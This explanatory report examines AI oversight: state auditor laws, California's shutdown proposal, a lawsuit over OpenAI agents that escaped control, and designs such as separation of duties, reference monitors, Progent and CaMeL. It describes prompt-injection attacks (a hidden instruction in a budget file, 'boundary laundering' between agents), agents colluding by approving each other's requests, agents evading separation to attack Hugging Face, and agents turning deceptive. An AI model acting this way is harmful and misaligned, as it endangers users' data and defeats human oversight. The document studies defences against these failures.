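OpenAI's June proposal treats California's and New York's laws and Illinois's SB 315 as a consensus that Congress should turn into national law, replacing the state rules. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws first, they would lapse before a federal system could work, because many of the tests that system needs do not exist yet.

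California has gone further than other states in regulating the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI. One of them, AB 1405, will require anyone who conducts or sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register first, starting in 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. Every report must describe the audit's limitations.

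SB 813 adds a higher tier of independent verification organisations and explicitly makes hiring one voluntary. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for these organisations and procedures for suspending them. A verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The verifier may still have an incentive to please the company in the hope of being hired again. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

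An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed August amendments that removed both the commission and the plan for the state to write safety standards, but it still considered a separate Californian system premature. The resulting law sets out who can be a verifier but does not require developers to use one.

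AI Frontiers reports that two other states have taken up the idea. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. Virginia is studying the model.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. A Republican and a Democrat released a draft in June, and supporters introduced the bill in the House in July, but it has not become law. Licensed organisations would audit how developers manage risk and would report to federal overseers, though developers would typically still select and pay their verifiers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the bill, arguing that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly.

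The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It commits the companies to internal controls and an outside auditor, but each company has considerable say over what the auditor may see. A company that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment and perhaps retaliation from the president.

### Institutes that can test but not compel

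Some governments have built up expertise without becoming regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, often before release. Public money funds both, so neither depends on fees from developers. But developers choose whether to give them access, and neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

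A government institute may still have resources that a private assessor cannot offer, such as secure computers and access to classified intelligence on weapons or hostile hackers. Khan argues that these are reasons for the government to do the testing itself, but adds that the government lacks the developers' methods and talent. Using classified intelligence in a model evaluation would also, according to Khan, need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not exist in usable form.

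A government can also change an institute's purpose quickly. CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration gave it a new name and mission in 2025 without a vote in Congress. Two proposals would give it a much larger role. OpenAI's blueprint would make it the main federal tester of frontier models, and the June draft bill would make it the body that licenses verifiers. Neither role would be well protected if a later administration lost interest in safety.

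### California's plan to order a shutdown

In November 2026 California published recommendations that a state agency had drawn up after consulting Hadfield and three other experts. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also limit how far AI systems may design their own successors.

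Licensed verifiers would examine developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence on the speed of its research. Under this arrangement, readers still might not see such evidence, but officials with no stake in Anthropic's share sale could check it. CalMatters reports that the panel also suggested considering whether the state should assign verifiers to developers, which would do the most to answer the objection about referees. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, and the law would protect contractors and former employees who expose wrongdoing.

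The state could order a shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger passed. These limits matter because a mistaken shutdown could disrupt hospitals, banks and other businesses that depend on the model.

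In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin adds that companies would have to prove their compliance. If they could not, a court could halt further development until they did. Wiblin campaigns for the plan and wants it stronger, but he expects legal challenges over free speech, due process and the limits of a state's authority beyond its borders. He notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, endorsed standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but did not mention the cap on AI research by AI.

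None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin says a law passed next year would normally take effect only in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

### Suing after the fact

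The state does not need new powers to sue an AI developer. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, both under general laws much older than frontier AI. The state alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by misleading people about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance because its possible harm to the public outweighed its value.

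Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A court could count violations in different ways, but if it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. That amount would be trivial for OpenAI, and an order to change how it tests its models would matter far more.

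OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and he pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

A lawsuit can obtain evidence that an invited assessor cannot. OpenAI kept its response to the attack outside the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation. But Attorney General Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena in October, and a court can order OpenAI to produce documents and witnesses. The attorney general also doesn't need an invitation from OpenAI.

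A suit, however, comes after the harm and may take years. A company may also become less candid if it sees the state use its own reports against it. That is a good reason to require developers to disclose every loss of control, so that they cannot protect themselves by staying silent. California's case would be much harder to bring against a developer that had little to disclose because it had monitored its agents poorly.

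### The case against a strong regulator

Of these overseers, a public regulator with powers like those of the European Commission has the most authority and, in law, the most access. Private verifiers may be more competent, but under most proposals they depend on the companies they check. An insurer has a motive to find problems but little evidence to work with. The main objections to a strong regulator are that it may lack speed, competence or independence.

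Regulation is often slow. Khan cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, for which officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later. Similarly, auditors do not have to join California's new registry until 2029, by which time developers may have released many generations of models. A regulator can act faster if the law gives it broad goals and lets it revise the details, but this gives officials more discretion.

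Expertise is scarce, and developers can pay more for it than a public agency can. Private verifiers face the same shortage. Wiblin, who supports them, admits that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government-run team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A small team of well-paid public specialists may be more realistic than the comparison with a large regulatory agency implies.

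A regulator can also come to depend on the industry for knowledge. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it tested. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whichever party has the most technical skill. Public consultation and written reasons make such influence easier to see, but they slow the regulator down. An agency that tries to keep pace with developers may therefore have to give up some protection against capture.

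Finally, politicians may direct the regulator for their own ends. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president can probably dismiss the heads of most federal agencies that enforce the law, so a federal AI regulator might spare a company that is friendly to the president or punish one that is critical. A state regulator would be outside the president's control but would still answer to state politicians with their own interests. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, but shutting down the company's main product would be a harder decision for a state that relies on the money.

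## Dividing powers among the parts of an AI system

Regulators and auditors usually examine a developer's systems over days or months. An AI agent can delete files or send money within seconds, so some checks have to operate inside the software. One such check is separation of duties, an old engineering rule that no one person or program may complete a sensitive operation alone. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces the rule to accounting and finance, and also points to imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

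David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, built separation of duties into a model of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that armies mainly want computers to keep secrets, whereas businesses mainly want to prevent fraud and error. In their example of a purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who did all four jobs could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived.

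In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. A person who certifies a program may not run it. Clark and Wilson accepted that employees could defeat these controls by conspiring, and suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that conspirators could not count on being assigned together.

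### Three designs with three branches

Recent designs for AI systems borrow from constitutions as well as from accounting. *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) treats a language model as the executive, which writes the text. A component called Dike acts as the legislature, applying ethical limits, and another called Eris acts as the judge.

In one of Chang's examples, a text claims that immigrants are "flooding" into a country and stealing jobs. Dike classifies the emotions in the text, finds that they fall outside the range the system's administrators allow, and proposes calmer wording. Eris argues against the change, for instance because it censors too much or ignores local culture. A setting makes their debate less combative with each round, and Chang's default values produce 12 rounds of rebuttal. If the two agree, the system rewrites the text; otherwise, human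 moderators decide.

Eris acts more like opposing counsel than a judge, since it always argues one side and no component decides between the two sides. The design also doesn't withhold information from either side, because each receives the other's arguments before replying.

Chang tested how well Dike classifies text, but gives no figures on whether Eris prevents excessive censorship. He used love letters because the language models refused to process the hate speech he had planned to use. On 24 letters he had set aside, Dike was 11.3 percentage points, or about three letters, more accurate at identifying tone than the language model GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 had also written Dike's training examples and helped set the correct answers, so the components were less independent than the division into three branches suggests.

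*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) maps the three branches of government onto tasks any collective agent must perform, natural or artificial: directing action, setting rules and interpreting them. One reason to separate these tasks in software, even if no component has ambitions, is that a component that both directs action and interprets the rules could interpret them to permit whatever it is already committed to doing.

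Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, sees a similar problem in AI agents that plan, carry out and evaluate their own work. Ruan calls this a "Logic Monopoly" and proposes dividing these powers among three branches. A legislative branch sets the terms of each task in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. Executing agents do the work in sealed computing environments that protect their memory. An adjudicating branch has a permanent log of the agents' decisions and checks the output before the system releases it or takes an irreversible step. It can refer difficult cases to a tribunal.

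Ruan cites a benchmark in which attacks on AI agents succeeded 84 percent of the time on average, and a simulated economy in which 31 percent of agents became deceptive during crises. These figures show that existing agents are vulnerable, but not that three branches would protect them. Ruan illustrates the proposal with a case study of a cross-border financial settlement, which exists only as a design. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and digital token the design uses.

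A month later, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) described a version for agents that belong to different owners. Agents propose and vote on the rules, software enforces them, and people judge disputes. The agents that make the rules see performance data but not the internal state of a job in progress. The agents that do the work see the contract but not the debate that produced it. The human judges see the work log and the votes but cannot give orders to the other two branches.

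### One job in AgentCity

Suppose a publisher pays to have a repair manual translated. An agent proposes splitting the job into translation, technical checking and layout, and needs at least five sponsors. A clerk, one of four agents the system provides, publishes data on past performance. The agents take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds, and rank all the options. The vote counts if at least 60 percent of them take part, and the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes.

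Software then checks that the plan stays within its budget and follows the basic rules, which people wrote and no agent can change. Another clerk, the Codifier, turns the plan into a smart contract by filling in a template. The system rejects the contract if it differs from the plan.

Agents now bid for the translation, which has a budget of $100. Quality counts for 60 percent of a bid's score and price for 40 percent. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 out of 1 asks for $80, and a newcomer, whose reputation starts at 0.5, asks for $50. If both have exactly the right skills, the established agent scores 0.62 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) and gets the work despite its higher price, because the newcomer scores only 0.50.

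Before anyone evaluates the translation, the agent has to submit a digital fingerprint of its work log, which prevents it from inventing a better log later. A monitoring program compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. If the program detects something odd, it freezes the job, and a panel of at least five people reviews it. Nobody with a tie to a participating agent may sit on the panel. The panel reads the log and can either lift the freeze or order a penalty that takes part of a deposit from the agent's human owner.

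When Ruan and Zhang published the paper, they had tested little of this. They had shown in a pilot with five agents that their planned experiment was feasible, but the main runs, with 200 agents, were still in progress. Those runs use a program in place of the human judges, so the results will provide little evidence of how well people would do the job.

AgentCity also separates powers less than its three branches suggest. The same agents can vote on a contract and then bid for the work, so the agent that wins may have taken part in the debate it is not supposed to see. The human panel can both amend and apply the basic rules, a combination Montesquieu warned against.

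Ruan and Zhang estimate that if someone took control of the Codifier and the program it uses to produce contracts, a hidden instruction would get past every check, including human review, 50 to 70 percent of the time. They consider this rate unacceptable for critical infrastructure and suggest requiring several independent Codifiers to produce the same contract.

### How much separation of duties stops

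Jing, an independent researcher, built a simpler system and attacked it. Four roles stand between an AI agent and the computer it works on. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* supports adding a monitoring branch like the auditor, because courts usually act only after someone complains.

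The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so an agent cannot get approval through persuasion. Each approval works only once and only for the exact file the gate examined. Otherwise, an agent could get a harmless file approved and then change its contents. When Jing made the executor recheck the file just before running it, the system blocked 90 percent of such tampering, up from 61 percent.

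Jing's test set has 313 cases, made up of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so Jing measured attack success on the other 117.

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
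| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A simple rule-based filter | 43.6% | 0% |
| The four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is a barrier in the operating system that limits which files a program can change. The sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the four roles, but it also caused all six cases in which the full system blocked an ordinary task. Separation of duties accounts for only part of the improvement, because a sandbox contains an agent whether or not its powers are divided. Even the drop from 43.6 to 30.8 percent came from several changes at once.

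Jing also tested three language models, including GPT-6 Astra, that were only instructed to get approval before doing anything dangerous. They let through 90 to 100 percent of a sample of disguised attacks and blocked at most 3 percent of ordinary tasks. Jing counted every request for approval as granted, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent might approve its own request. The four-role system was scored the same way but on a larger set of cases, so the comparison is only approximate. It still suggests that an instruction to seek approval does little unless something outside the model enforces it.

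The full system is less safe than its best figure implies. On a separate measure, it wrongly allowed 23 percent of dangerous operations, although a person might have refused some of them. The sandbox results in the table also come from a simulation. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real sandbox, five took effect. The simulation had predicted a similar share, but none of those five.

Running the attacks exposed four faults that no design review had found. One made the gate refuse certain requests automatically, which looked like caution in the statistics. Another caused the log the auditor relies on to lose 31 percent of its records when eight programs wrote to it at once, until Jing fixed it. Jing designed both the system and the test, and ran everything on one Windows computer, so the results need independent replication.

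### Agents that approve each other's requests

Jing cites an objection from Kovrr, a cybersecurity company. Kovrr argues that separation of duties works among people because "a human cannot approve their own request", but that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

Suppose a company allows one agent to order supplies but requires another agent to approve each order. The purchasing agent can start a helper agent, tell it that the order is routine, and have it approve the order. The log then shows two names, but the purchasing agent has in effect approved its own order. It may have done this because it was the quickest way to finish its task, without intending fraud. Clark and Wilson's list of who may do what is of little use if one party can appear on it under several names.

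AgentCity offers a partial remedy. It records the human owner of every agent, and agents created by other agents inherit their creator's owner. A system could therefore require the approver to have a different owner. This would not help a company that owns all the agents involved, but the company could use a person or a fixed program like Jing's gate as the approver. Jing did not study collusion between agents, so the measurements do not show how well the four roles would withstand it.

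Ruan and Zhang calculate how collusion would weaken one of AgentCity's checks. For valuable tasks, three agents do the same work and the system accepts a result if two agree. Suppose an honest agent has a 50 percent chance of noticing a subtle manipulation. With three honest agents, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³), and with two it is 75 percent. With only one, the chance of catching the manipulation falls to zero, because the two colluding agents can outvote the honest one. The calculation assumes that honest agents make their mistakes independently, which may not be true if they run on the same model.

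AgentCity also looks for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways. The planned experiment tests this with five agents that submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest pattern to detect. They warn that agents coordinating only on the most important votes might escape detection indefinitely.

### Whether a component can have a will of its own

In Madison's scheme, each department of government had its own appointments, its own interests and the means to resist the others. A software component can have the means to resist, since Jing's gate can refuse whatever the planner drafts. But one company usually writes the planner, the gate and the auditor, and can rewrite all of them. In Chang's design, administrators who find Dike too strict can widen the range it allows. Whoever runs the computer can also change the rules in Jing's design, although the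 agent cannot.

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), an architect at IBM, tries to confine this power to one layer of a company's software. One layer proposes an action, another decides on it, and a third issues the permission to act. He argues that only the deciding layer could by itself widen what the agents may do, provided that the components supplying its information are intact. He reports no tests. If he is right, a company would know which layer to guard most closely, but whoever could edit that layer would still control the whole system.

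These designs can therefore protect a company from its agents, and other people from the agents' mistakes. They offer little protection from a company that wants the dangerous result, and in that respect they resemble Venice's tribunals.

One reply is that some checks do not depend on anyone's motives. Madison relied on ambition because an official can choose not to use a veto, whereas Jing's gate automatically applies its rules to every request that reaches it. But the gate misses dangers that its rules do not describe. In Jing's test, about three in ten disguised attacks got past the four roles before the sandbox was added.

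Where a check requires judgement, a designer can try to build one component to oppose another. Chang gives Eris the task of opposing Dike, so the opposition does not depend on rivalry. But the operator controls how hard Eris argues, and a component built to oppose every decision would oppose the good ones too.

Ruan and Zhang instead use deposits, put down by an AI agent's owner, to deter cheating. The deposits in their prototype are so small that they would deter only frauds worth less than about ten cents. For a job worth $100,000, they calculate that the owner would have to deposit about $376,000, because they put the chance of detection at about 80 percent and assume that the owner loses only a third of the deposit if the agent is caught. If the owner lost all of it, about $124,000 would be enough, which is still more than the job is worth. Because the owner bears the loss, deposits prevent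 cheating only if the owner then corrects or replaces the agent.

AgentCity comes closest to giving its parts separate wills, because its agents belong to different people and no single owner can rewrite the basic rules. But those wills belong to the owners, who can check one another through the software. Ruan and Zhang assume that most owners act in good faith, and accept that the design fails if none of its three branches is honest.

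Another reply is that software can divide information more strictly than any government can. A developer can give a component only the files it needs and erase its memory after each task, whereas two officials may talk privately. Collusion should be harder for a component that does not know whose work it is checking, as it is for Laffont and Martimort's divided regulators.

These divisions, though, have to hold in practice. OpenAI meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face separate, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. Strict division can also leave a checker without the context it needs to recognise a problem.

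### Where people still decide

Chang's design, AgentCity and Jing's system all leave some decisions to people, but under different conditions. In Chang's design, human moderators step in only when Dike and Eris disagree, so a mistake that both make may never reach a person. Jing's gate sends a person any case that it neither allows nor refuses, and it treats silence as a refusal, so a supervisor's absence never counts as approval. Jing warns that people can be persuaded to approve dangerous requests, but did not measure how often this happens.

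People could not check everything. Ruan and Zhang give the example of a job that uses 50 small programs, each with three links to others. At five minutes a link, a person would need 12.5 hours to inspect all 150 links, which is longer than most such jobs take. AgentCity therefore relies largely on software to pick out suspicious cases for the human panel. The panel depends on that software much as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends on executives.

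Unlike the components, human judges can have a reputation to protect and interests that differ from the operator's, but that depends on who appoints them. A company that used Chang's or Jing's system would probably employ the moderators or approvers itself and could replace those who refused too often.

AgentCity's judges are better protected from the parties, but they also discipline one another. Each judge puts up a deposit, and two-thirds of the panel must agree before a judge loses it. On a panel of seven, the size Ruan and Zhang recommend, that means five votes, so three colluding judges could protect each other from any penalty.

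## Placing the overseer outside the model

Jing's policy gate, a program that an AI agent cannot persuade, follows a design more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how to stop a malicious user who was entitled to log in. Locks and guards cannot stop such a user, so the computer itself has to control which files and programs each user can reach.

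Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a small, protected program that every access request must pass through. It uses a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. Each cell lists what that user may do with that file, such as read it or change it. When a program asks to open a file, the monitor looks up the cell and allows or refuses the request.

Anderson set three requirements:

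- *The monitor must always run.* If some programs can skip the check, somebody has to verify those programs as carefully as the monitor itself.
- *Nothing it watches may alter it.* A program that could edit the table could give itself access to anything.
- *It must be small enough to verify.* Testers have to be able to examine all of it, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

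A Honeywell system of the time fell short. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that check, even when working on a user's behalf. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Anderson also put little trust in expert teams that try to break into systems, because a team that fails may have missed a flaw.

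### A request to send a file

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to send the March budget to Priya in accounts. A separate program stands between the agent and the company's files and email. For this task, the program allows the agent to read files in the budget folder and send the March budget to Priya's address. It blocks everything else.

The agent opens the folder, where one file contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send the whole folder to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model reads during a task. If the agent follows the instruction, it asks to send the folder. The program checks the file and the recipient against its rules, finds no rule that allows the request, and returns an error. The agent then asks to send the March budget to Priya, and the program allows the email.

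The program can be small because it does not have to recognise the attack or interpret the budget. But it works only if the agent has no other way to send files, such as uploading them through a web browser. The program also cannot detect mistakes in the budget or salaries that Priya should not see.

### Progent and CaMeL

In the Air Force, clearances and classifications already settled who could see what. An AI agent needs different permissions for each task, so somebody has to keep writing new rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a language model, which reads the user's request and lists which tools the agent may use, and with which files or recipients. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against the list.

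The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more about the task. Before a change takes effect, a solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any change that adds a permission needs approval. In tests, 6 percent of updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace messages while attackers plant instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers automatically approved every added permission to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, 3.9 percent of attacks still worked, mostly because the malicious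 tools closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, changes the agent itself by dividing its work between two language models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). In the budget example, the planning model would see the employee's request but not the files, and would write a short program to find the March budget and send it to Priya. The second model could read the budget, for instance to summarise it, but would have no tools. The hidden line might spoil the summary, but it could not add another email to the plan. The software that runs the plan also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block sending private data to someone with no right to read it.

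Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection because the planning model commits to a plan before it has seen the data. An agent that needs another tool halfway through cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models.

The paper reports that stronger models tend to lose less performance with CaMeL, but the pattern is uneven. GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5 to 82.1 percent, while Claude Fable 5, which scored slightly higher without CaMeL, fell from 88.4 to 67.0 percent. Ilia Shumailov, one of the paper's authors, also helped design CaMeL.

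*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a less favourable comparison on AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, whereas Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59. At least 20 attacks, or about 3 percent, got past Progent, compared with 1 percent in Shi and colleagues' tests. The comparison used adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, which may have affected the results. CaMeL, for example, needs a full description of what each tool returns, because its planning model must write the program before seeing any output.

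### What changed in 2026

Companies increasingly use teams of agents, in which a coordinator gives instructions to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a team can be insecure even if CaMeL protects every member. In their experiment, a user wanted a summary of job applicants' details sent to a colleague. One agent read the details from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third agent sent the message. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outsider as well.

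The database agent and the coordinator both treated the hidden instruction as data, so it did not change their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to the next.

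Their solution is to give agents a separate channel for data and have the software reject any instruction that includes a tool's output. On an extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with the separate channel. However, GPT-5.5's success on ordinary tasks fell from 86.6 percent without protection to 66.0 percent with the full system.

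None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without the protection, so the benchmark showed a drawback and no benefit for this model. The protection may still be useful against other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model.

The software that enforces CaMeL's rules also has a known flaw. It can still label a value as trusted after untrusted data has indirectly determined that value. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify is harder to meet when the monitor must follow data through a whole program.

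Other work has extended these designs or tested them under harsher assumptions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the separation to agents that operate a computer as a person would. Progent cannot yet supervise such agents because its rules cover only text. *Bounded Agents* (2026) puts the checks in the infrastructure around the model. Its security test inserted malicious requests directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. This is close to Anderson's assumption that the user is hostile. The protection reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

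### Permitted is not the same as wise

Fixed rules can determine whether an action is permitted, but not whether it is a good idea. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into preferring the seller's product to other valid options. The user asked the agent to buy something, so the purchase breaks no rule. Progent also cannot block harmful advice, since an agent can give it without using a tool.

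A checker can recognize a poor purchase only if it understands the products and what the user wants. At present, that takes a person or another language model. A language model is far more complex than the operating system that Anderson considered too large to verify, and the text that misled the agent might mislead it too. The checks that are easiest to verify are therefore the least useful for judging whether an action is wise.

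Progent has this problem too. Its checker applies the rules exactly, but a language model writes most of them. If the model drafts a rule that lets the agent email anyone in the company, the checker will enforce it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them too. It also warns that hostile text could cause the model to relax the rules. Requiring approval for new permissions is a good defence against this if the approver reads the requests.

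A system can combine fixed rules with judgement. The rules forbid the worst actions, such as deleting backups or paying an unknown account, while a person or a model judges what the agent does within those limits. Progent allows this by letting an organisation set permanent rules that the drafted ones cannot override. The permanent rules limit the damage from a poor judgement, though the agent may still do its task badly.

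### The case for an external judgment layer

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues more broadly that judgement must be located apart from the reasoning it oversees. He compares governing to refereeing, and argues that a football match officiated by one of the teams has no refereeing at all, rather than poor refereeing. He also makes the practical argument that if a model checks its own answers and its values drift, its checks drift with them. Even a perfect self-check would not satisfy him, because nobody outside could confirm that it was perfect.

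The argument about drift is strongest against a model that judges itself. Sawaf accepts that a checker can be reliable if it fails independently of the system it checks, as a thermostat fails independently of the room it measures. A program with fixed rules might meet that condition even on the same company's computers. His case against a developer's own monitor therefore depends mainly on the need for outside confirmation, which has more to do with institutions than with software.

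Sawaf proposes a "discrete judgment intermediate", a layer between an AI system and its users. Each prompt would pass through the layer before reaching the system, and each answer or action would pass through it before taking effect. The company operating the AI system could not build, host or maintain the layer. The layer would be accountable to another body and apply rules written by governments. It would have to work as fast as the AI system, and outsiders could inspect its decisions.

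The proposal is still an outline. Sawaf reports no tests, leaves the technical design to a later paper, and does not settle which bodies would run the layer. He wants the layer to deal with everything from false answers to disinformation campaigns. Fixed rules could not do that, so the layer would probably need a complex model of its own, which would be hard to verify.

He also excludes AI models that run locally or only in isolated environments. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI believed it had isolated, so a layer between the company's products and their users would not have detected it.

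Rahul Chandel, a software engineer, takes nearly the opposite position in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM), where he argues for building the rules into the system itself. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, but each new algorithm had to wait weeks for legal review. A reader objected that governance requires a separation of powers. Chandel replied that people would write the rules, and that the system would stop and refer complex cases to a person. He and Sawaf agree that checks have to run at the speed of the software, but disagree about who should control them.

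### Who can switch the monitor off

A monitor is technically separate if the model cannot alter or avoid it, and institutionally separate if the developer cannot do so either. Anderson saw that technical separation does not guarantee institutional separation. He warned that nobody could rule out a "trap door", a hidden way around the checks, as long as the manufacturer maintained a computer's software. He wanted people with security clearances to write the critical parts in a secure environment. Sawaf makes a similar point about the filters AI companies place between a model and its users, which the companies can reconfigure or remove.

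To prevent this, someone else could run the monitor. None of the tests above compared different operators, so the comparison below is an inference from how these designs work.

| Who runs the monitor | Access it needs | What it could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own systems, which it already controls | Any monitored action, including during internal tests | The developer can switch it off |
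| Customer | The agent's requests to the customer's files, accounts and tools | Actions in the customer's own systems | It cannot see the developer's tests or other customers |
| Third party | Live requests, and control of something the agent needs, such as a password | Actions that need that password | The client may be able to end the contract |
| Regulator | Live requests and the monitor's code, with a legal right to both | Whatever actions the law covers | It could read or censor private conversations |

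Customers could start running an outside monitor soonest. Progent has a version that a user can install without changing the agent, by routing the agent's connections through a separate program, but it does not check tools built into the agent. Customers have a strong motive to protect their own files and money but less reason to protect strangers, and a customer who wanted to use the agent for crime would remove the monitor.

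A third party that only receives copies of an agent's requests can report a problem but not prevent it, and the developer could stop sending the copies. The third party has more power if it holds something the agent needs. For example, if a payment requires a password that only the third party has, the agent cannot pay anyone without the third party's approval. This would not work inside the developer's own network, where the developer controls the passwords.

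A regulator could make it illegal to run certain models without an approved monitor, which would also cover internal tests. But if a public body ran Sawaf's layer, that body would receive everything people typed to an AI system. A fault in the layer could also cut off every service that depended on it.

A less intrusive arrangement would leave the monitor with the developer but keep a log, which the developer could not edit, of every time someone changed the monitor's rules or switched it off. The developer could still do either, but a regulator or an embedded evaluator could find out by inspecting the log, without reading users' conversations.

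## Whether AI checkers fail independently

A program with fixed rules cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise, so developers also use language models to check other models' work. Adding more checkers helps only to the extent that they miss different mistakes.

### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker misses 10 percent of the errors that got past the first, so only 1 percent of all errors get past both.

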